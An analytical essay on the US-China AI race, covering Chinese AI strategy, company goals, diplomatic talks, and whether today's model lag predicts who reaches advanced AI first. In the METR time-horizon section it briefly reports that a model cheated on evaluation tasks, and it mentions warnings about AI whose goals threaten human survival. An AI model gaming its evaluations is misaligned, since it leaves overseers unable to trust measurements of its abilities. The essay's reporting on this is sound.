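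A world model predicts the next state of an environment instead of the next word. Given a picture of a cup at the edge of a table and the action "push", it should predict a falling cup. A robot could use such a model to simulate several actions and choose the best one before it moves. BAAI predicted that world models would become the main route to AGI in 2026, and ByteDance treats them as one route. Qian notes that Google DeepMind and the US company World Labs build them too, so work on world models does not distinguish China from the US.

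Of the approaches to AI that China is pursuing, only large language models have a long record of results that outsiders can compare with American ones. In language models, China was about six months behind the United States on Epoch AI's scale for most of 2026.

### Brain-inspired systems

Brain emulation would copy the neurons and connections of a real brain, whereas a language model gets its connection strengths from training on data. A less ambitious approach borrows only some features of the brain. In a spiking neural network, for example, an artificial neuron adds up incoming signals and sends a brief pulse only when the total passes a threshold. Staying silent the rest of the time can save energy on suitable chips. The neurons in a standard language model instead pass on numbers for every token.

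CSET also describes hybrid systems that use brain-computer interfaces. Sensors record signals from a person's brain and software interprets them, so that the person and the machine can work on a task together. These systems differ even more from a language model because a living brain does part of the work.

CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* links the interest in such alternatives to language models' cost, power consumption and unreliable answers. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, told The Washington Times (2025) that adding parameters would not be enough for human-level AI, which would also need further modules and eventually a body. Beijing and Shanghai are the main centres of brain-inspired research in China. Hannas and colleagues report no test in which a brain-inspired system matched a leading language model, so this research is better evidence of Chinese scientists'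 hopes than of their current capabilities.

### Embodied AI

An embodied system learns from the results of its own actions. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, says developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images, and then give it hands and feet. The system then repeats a loop in which it acts, observes what happens and uses the outcome to update its model. A language model can learn from text that wet glasses are slippery, but a robot that drops one can also record how hard it was gripping and hold the next glass more firmly.

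The contrast with language models is less sharp than it sounds, because a coding agent can also learn from consequences when developers train it on programs that either pass or fail a test. The main technical difference is where the feedback comes from. A computer can run thousands of programs at once and restart any of them, while a robot can't undo a mistake such as breaking a glass. But the physical world also provides experience of weight, friction and touch, which software tests lack.

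China's central and local governments support this route with money and plans. In February 2025 Beijing's city government set out to develop more than 100 key technologies, deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027. A national guide from October 2024 grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which, G5, is AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes state-funded institutes that explore embodied routes to AGI while large models still receive a significant part of China's investment.

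The published numbers mostly measure activity. Beijing's Haidian district alone has 297 embodied AI companies. CSET counted 43 papers on embodied AI from Tsinghua University between January 2022 and September 2025, more than from any other Chinese institution. The top twelve institutions together had 199, a modest number for nearly four years, though broader search terms would probably have found more. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that it is hard to verify how well Chinese systems transfer skills from simulation to the real world.

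GPT-6 Astra's success in controlling robot arms also weakens the argument that AI needs a body to understand physical space, although touch remains a problem. Many supporters of embodied AI do not see it as a replacement for language models. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expects a language model to serve as the robot's brain, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao believes large models will remain the foundation.

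### What Chinese and American companies do

The products companies build and sell are better evidence of their aims than their statements about AGI. Such statements are easy to make, and companies in both countries have investors to impress. Zhang Peng, for example, described the loop of brain, hands and feet shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public.

Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, compare their models with American ones on the same benchmarks. They may do this mainly to attract customers, but that would still mean they are competing with American developers for the same customers. The models are also similar in design, since DeepSeek's and Moonshot's main models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b all use mixture of experts. The designs of closed American models are mostly secret, so they can be compared for only part of the field.

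The overlap is clearest in coding agents, in which Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot all invest heavily. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system, which feeds records of its agents' work back into training, found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian argues that both efforts are close to what Silicon Valley calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, although neither organization used that term. According to Graylin, the US coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

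American companies also work on driverless cars and humanoid robots, and some release open-weight models. Froman describes an American wager on AGI, but also writes that AI in the United States has mostly taken the form of consumer apps and business software, because those bring near-term profits.

The two countries' conduct differs most in spending on computing power, but US export controls make that spending a poor guide to what Chinese companies want. When Washington began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted the imports to protect its own chip industry, so Chinese companies could not show whether they would choose scale if they could. Kimi K3's large size suggests that at least one of them does not avoid large models on principle.

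The five-year plan also suggests that China's government is pursuing scale as well as efficiency. In DigiChina's forum, the analyst Kendra Schaefer interprets the plan's computing measures as an attempt to get more out of existing hardware. One measure would move companies onto shared cloud services, where China's utilization rate is about 28%, compared with about 60% in the United States. But under the same plan, China would also explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters.

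### Governments and companies have different aims

Many versions of the different-races claim compare American companies with the Chinese government. Froman, for instance, compares US firms' spending on ever-larger models with Beijing's plan for industry. This mixes the difference between the two countries with the difference between a company and a state, and the contrast is less dramatic when they are separated.

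| | Government | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The most powerful systems, plus adoption, manufacturing and exports | OpenAI and Anthropic aim to automate AI research, and other firms focus on cars, robots or business software |
| China | Adoption, industrial upgrading and self-reliance, with a brief mention of AGI since March 2026 | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai name AGI or superhuman AI as a goal, and Huawei stresses practical uses |

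Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (also known as Eddie Wu), looks beyond AGI and expects AI to improve itself through repeated contact with the physical world until it surpasses human intelligence. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, by contrast, says that China's focus is on using AI for practical problems of development. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) cites an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university, who says that the big Chinese companies do pursue AGI but that the idea does not drive Communist Party policy.

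In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They saw no sign of a large state project to build it, and thought the real AGI race was between American companies. This was a reasonable reading of government policy at the time, but it fits DeepSeek and Alibaba less well.

The government's own language changed slightly in March 2026, when it promised in the 15th Five-Year Plan to "explore" paths to AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, but Qian points out that the plan lists general-purpose large models separately, which makes AGI the more likely meaning. But the mention takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document,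 as the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes.

### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The name mostly reflects President Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence", which he proposed replacing with "super intelligence", rather than a decision by both governments to focus on superintelligence. The Chinese version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an "AI Dialogue".

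The talks were about risks more than goals. At the summit, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing was also courting other countries with open-source AI at the time. That is consistent with the AI Plus plan's chapter on global cooperation.

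A week later, China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) covered a report on China's approach to generative AI. It describes a shift from focusing "solely on technological development" to including practical application and regulation. This fits poorly with the idea that China had preferred application all along, though the AI Plus plan was already a year old.

The way Chinese institutions discuss advanced AI changed more clearly. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on the risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers thought the article expressed the journal's own view rather than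 a shift in policy, and it did not call for slowing down. Meanwhile, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

A few days after the *Qiushi* article, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. None of these statements shows that either government replaced its earlier aims. In November, Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) still described Beijing as focusing mainly on diffusion and global influence. The company statements make it harder to say that Chinese developers have the same focus.

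### What follows if the claim is true

If China really did care only about adoption and machines, a chatbot comparison would still be correct about chatbots, but it would not show whether China's AI policy had succeeded. If voters preferred the best American model to a Chinese one in 56% of contests, that result would hold whatever the Chinese developer had been trying to build.

To judge whether AI Plus has succeeded, researchers would have to measure what the policy is meant to achieve. They could check whether factories using AI had fewer defects, or rural clinics using it made better diagnoses, than similar ones without it. Meeting the 70% target would not be enough, because a device can be widespread without being useful. The same applies to the United States, where a low number of robot installations does not mean that a company trying to automate research has failed.

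The claim is also irrelevant to some reasons for testing models. A bank that may face an AI-assisted cyberattack needs to know how well a model can hack, whatever its developer's goals are.

The evidence supports the claim better for governments than for companies, so it matters which organisations a comparison covers. DeepSeek and OpenAI both want AGI, build general-purpose models and publish results on some of the same tests, so ranking their models judges both companies by a goal they have chosen. Articles about the AI race also cover Unitree, another Chinese company, but it has much less in common with OpenAI.

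## Using today's gap to forecast the race

Many forecasts are based on the assumption that the current lag between public American and Chinese models will persist. By that logic, if China is seven months behind now, an American company will build AGI about seven months before a Chinese one. Other forecasts apply the same reasoning to AI that can automate AI research, because the first company to have it might greatly increase its lead.

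The best-known scenario built on such a lag is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a fictional Chinese company is about six months behind its American rival in mid-2026 and steals the rival's model weights in early 2027. By autumn, the American company leads by only two months and must choose between continuing to race and slowing down to make its AI safe.

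The group has since revised its dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

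Kokotajlo's expected date moved by about a year, which is longer than most estimates of China's lag. The predicted winner may stay the same, because an error about the pace of AI usually shifts both countries' dates together. The order of arrival depends only on the lag, so the forecast is no more reliable than the assumption that the lag will last.

Policy arguments often treat American companies' lead as time they could spend on safety work. With a seven-month lead, they could spend three months and still be four ahead, but with a two-month lead they could spend almost none. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Opponents of regulation reply that China would not slow down. Graylin rejects that reply, partly because China already regulates its AI companies heavily and restricts their purchases of Nvidia chips. The lead is usually calculated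 from public models, although the companies' internal models matter more.

### Unreleased models

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. For February and March 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the best public models and judged that companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones. The hidden advantage was therefore proportionally larger for work that a company could hand over with little checking.

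Some finished models are in use but available only to selected organisations, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview was when it launched in April 2026. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own results for the model into a score of about 161 on Epoch AI's index, with a range from 158 to 166. According to Epoch AI's September data, the public GPT-5.5 Pro reached a similar score before the end of April, so in this case public models lagged the restricted one by only a few weeks.

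Governments can also change what is public. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models about a month before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). An order like this lowers the public frontier overnight, but the developer's researchers keep their knowledge. scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty, and that GPT-6 had already finished training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

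Chinese companies have internal models too, but outsiders know much less about them. Moonshot's team used an early version of K3 for its own engineering before the launch, and Graylin notes that the Chinese government reviews models before their public release. Delays on both sides enter the calculation:

lag between finished models = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

If the public lag is six months, the American delay is two months and the Chinese delay is one, the real lag is seven months. If the Chinese delay is three months instead, the real lag is five. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the lag. The Chinese delay is the least certain number in the formula, so it is a matter of judgement whether the real lag is longer or shorter than the public one, though there is better evidence for long delays on the American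 side.

### How long the follower needs

Published lags measure how long ago American companies passed China's current level, but the budget argument needs an estimate of how long a Chinese company will take to reach the current American level. If American companies stopped advancing today, their lead would last until a Chinese company caught up, which could take more or less time than the published lag.

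In July 2026 the blogger scaling01 made both a backward-looking and a forward-looking estimate of the gap. The backward-looking estimate put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. In the forward-looking estimate, the trend line for Chinese models reached Mythos Preview's score of 161 on March 7, 2027, which scaling01 called a gap of 11 months. That figure counts from Mythos Preview's launch in April, and the wait is less than eight months from K3's announcement. Trend lines for individual companies reached that score earlier, on December 23, 2026 for Moonshot and December 31 for Z.ai, both less than six months after K3's announcement.

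The two kinds of lag diverge when the leader speeds up and the follower does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one possible case. According to Ifeng's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes His Mind* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index until October 2025, and about 29 points a year since then. If a leader improves by 29 points a year, a follower improves by 15, and the leader starts 7 points ahead, the gap grows to 21 points after one year.

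| | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 2.9 months | 5.6 months |
| One year later | 21 | 8.7 months | 16.8 months |

The backward-looking lag triples within a year even though the follower never slows down. A forecaster who expects the lag to stay the same is therefore assuming that the follower will speed up as much as the leader does, a few months later.

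### The same lag at a faster pace

Even a constant lag means more when progress is faster. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon for METR and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay, the ratio between their time horizons is

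2^(lag / doubling time).

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

The middle column uses METR's earlier estimate of 129 days. With a seven-month lag, when the leader can do 24-hour tasks, the follower can do 12-hour tasks at the slow pace but only about 6-hour tasks at the fast one.

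These ratios can be misleading because a tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less for the best models of late 2026, whose horizons are all far above 30 minutes.

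The estimates of human working time are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in these estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that affects all models alike also cancels out of the ratio between two countries, so the table is more reliable than any single horizon.

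A seven-month lag would matter most if AI began to improve itself. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, so a follower seven months behind would still not have automated coding when the leader was more than halfway to superintelligence.

Graylin doubts that being first would decide the race, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that rivals would copy any system, much as the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. Graylin also points out that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. This delay is a good objection for weapons and government services, but a weaker one for research inside an AI company, where staff can use a new model the day it is finished.

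### Time horizons of Chinese models

Time horizons are closer to research work than exam questions are, but METR has measured few Chinese models. METR's fullest results date from mid-2025.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
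| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

At 50% reliability, DeepSeek's model had just passed the Claude model of October 2024, putting it seven months behind. At 80%, it had passed only the Claude model of June 2024, putting it eleven months behind. o3's lead over DeepSeek's model also grows, from a factor of 3 at 50% to more than 5 at 80%. The margins of error are wide (13 to 64 minutes for DeepSeek's 50% figure), and METR spent only about one working day trying to improve each Chinese model's performance, less than it had spent on some earlier models. Still, measuring at 50% may understate the lag for someone who needs dependable work.

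The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026, but its last Chinese entry is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. METR warns that the list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

The forum user louismegatron used METR's data to argue that Chinese models could match American ones by trying each task twice, at a lower total price. A model that succeeds 30% of the time should succeed at least once in two independent attempts 51% of the time. After a reader objected, louismegatron looked at individual tasks and withdrew the claim. Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed tasks beyond a certain length, while the American models sometimes succeeded. Repeating an attempt does not help a model that has almost no chance of success, and long tasks matter most for automating research.

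The American figures have become uncertain as well. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at about 17 hours, but the range was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 when it counted it as success, and considered neither figure robust. Kinniment and colleagues have since added harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours.

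### AI that speeds up AI research

A company whose models accelerate its own research may extend its lead, whatever its rivals score on benchmarks. After studying this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its earlier level. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

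Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions because it "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that the company thinks it has valuable research methods its rivals do not yet have. A comparison of public models would miss such an advantage until it showed up in a later release.

At OpenAI, AI still helps much more with some research tasks than with others. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

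Judgement may be a harder barrier. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most comparisons of countries use tasks with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence of which country has the better AI for choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises a similar concern about the general trend. Three of its four measures showed faster progress, but all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

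Chinese models do well on at least one skill that research teams need. scaling01 ranked K3 equal to Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels for AI chips. Faster kernels reduce the chip time each experiment needs, which helps most where chips are scarce.

### Computing power

Computing power limits how large a model a company can train and how many experiments it can run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. If so, a chip shortage is less of an obstacle to matching a particular Claude model than forecasters had assumed. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important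 resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to separate the two inputs:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone, including work by AI, raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If so, the same AI assistant would raise the pace much less at a company that can't get more chips.

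The formula also predicts that a laboratory with equal labour and a tenth of the computing power progresses at about 35% of the leader's pace. But Chinese developers have worked with fewer chips for years without falling steadily further behind. Followers probably need fewer experiments because the leaders have already shown which ideas work, and distillation may also help them. A company that took the lead would lose both advantages.

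Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a near-doubling of speed, mostly from extra AI labour, rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would block such gains. He does not rule out a bottleneck later on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic, which has far better access to chips than its Chinese competitors.

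The supply of chips to China is hard to forecast. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in late November, after the US tightened its rules on overseas data centres. Nvidia had already stopped selling them to China. The site also cites a Bloomberg report that at least two Chinese data centres were running advanced Nvidia chips that the US had not approved for export to China.

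### Forecasts that the lag will grow, hold or vanish

Despite these problems, the current lag is a sensible starting point for a forecast. On Epoch AI's scale, it averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and about six in 2026. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. The lag did not grow as American progress sped up, so Chinese developers must have sped up too. A forecaster who knew nothing else could reasonably guess six months for next year.

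Today's gap is a weaker guide to the more distant future. Past lags date from when American companies released most of their best models within months, so Chinese developers could study and imitate them. Lifland and colleagues also warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights. Such a theft would shorten the lag abruptly, and it can't be predicted by extrapolating from past lags.

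A steady lag can also hide a change in what the follower's models are good for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that using one set of benchmarks for all models distorts the history of the gap. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, but K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

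Forecasts from the second half of 2026 disagree about whether the gap will narrow or widen. In July, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks". Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covered a September report by Mozilla. Two months later, Ahmed warned on the same website that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

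scaling01 even obtained both answers from one model release. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend lines had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February. On Epoch AI's index, the lines never crossed. The first forecast has aged badly. Artificial Analysis has since replaced much of its index, so nobody can check the prediction on the original scale, and Claude Fable 5.2 widened the American lead on the new one.

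Ahmed's forecast is better founded than a trend line because it is based on causes that could slow Chinese developers and that older data could not reflect. But Graylin observes that the gap shrank during earlier rounds of export controls, by his estimate from 12–14 months to 2–3 months. Tighter controls may therefore lengthen the lag less than their supporters expect.

scaling01's forward-looking estimate offers an early test. The 90% band around the Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's level between December 28, 2026, and June 18, 2027. If a Chinese model gets there before the new year, the lag is shrinking faster than the trend implied. If none has done so by late June, Chinese developers will have taken more than 14 months to match a model from April 2026, and Ahmed's nine months will look too low.
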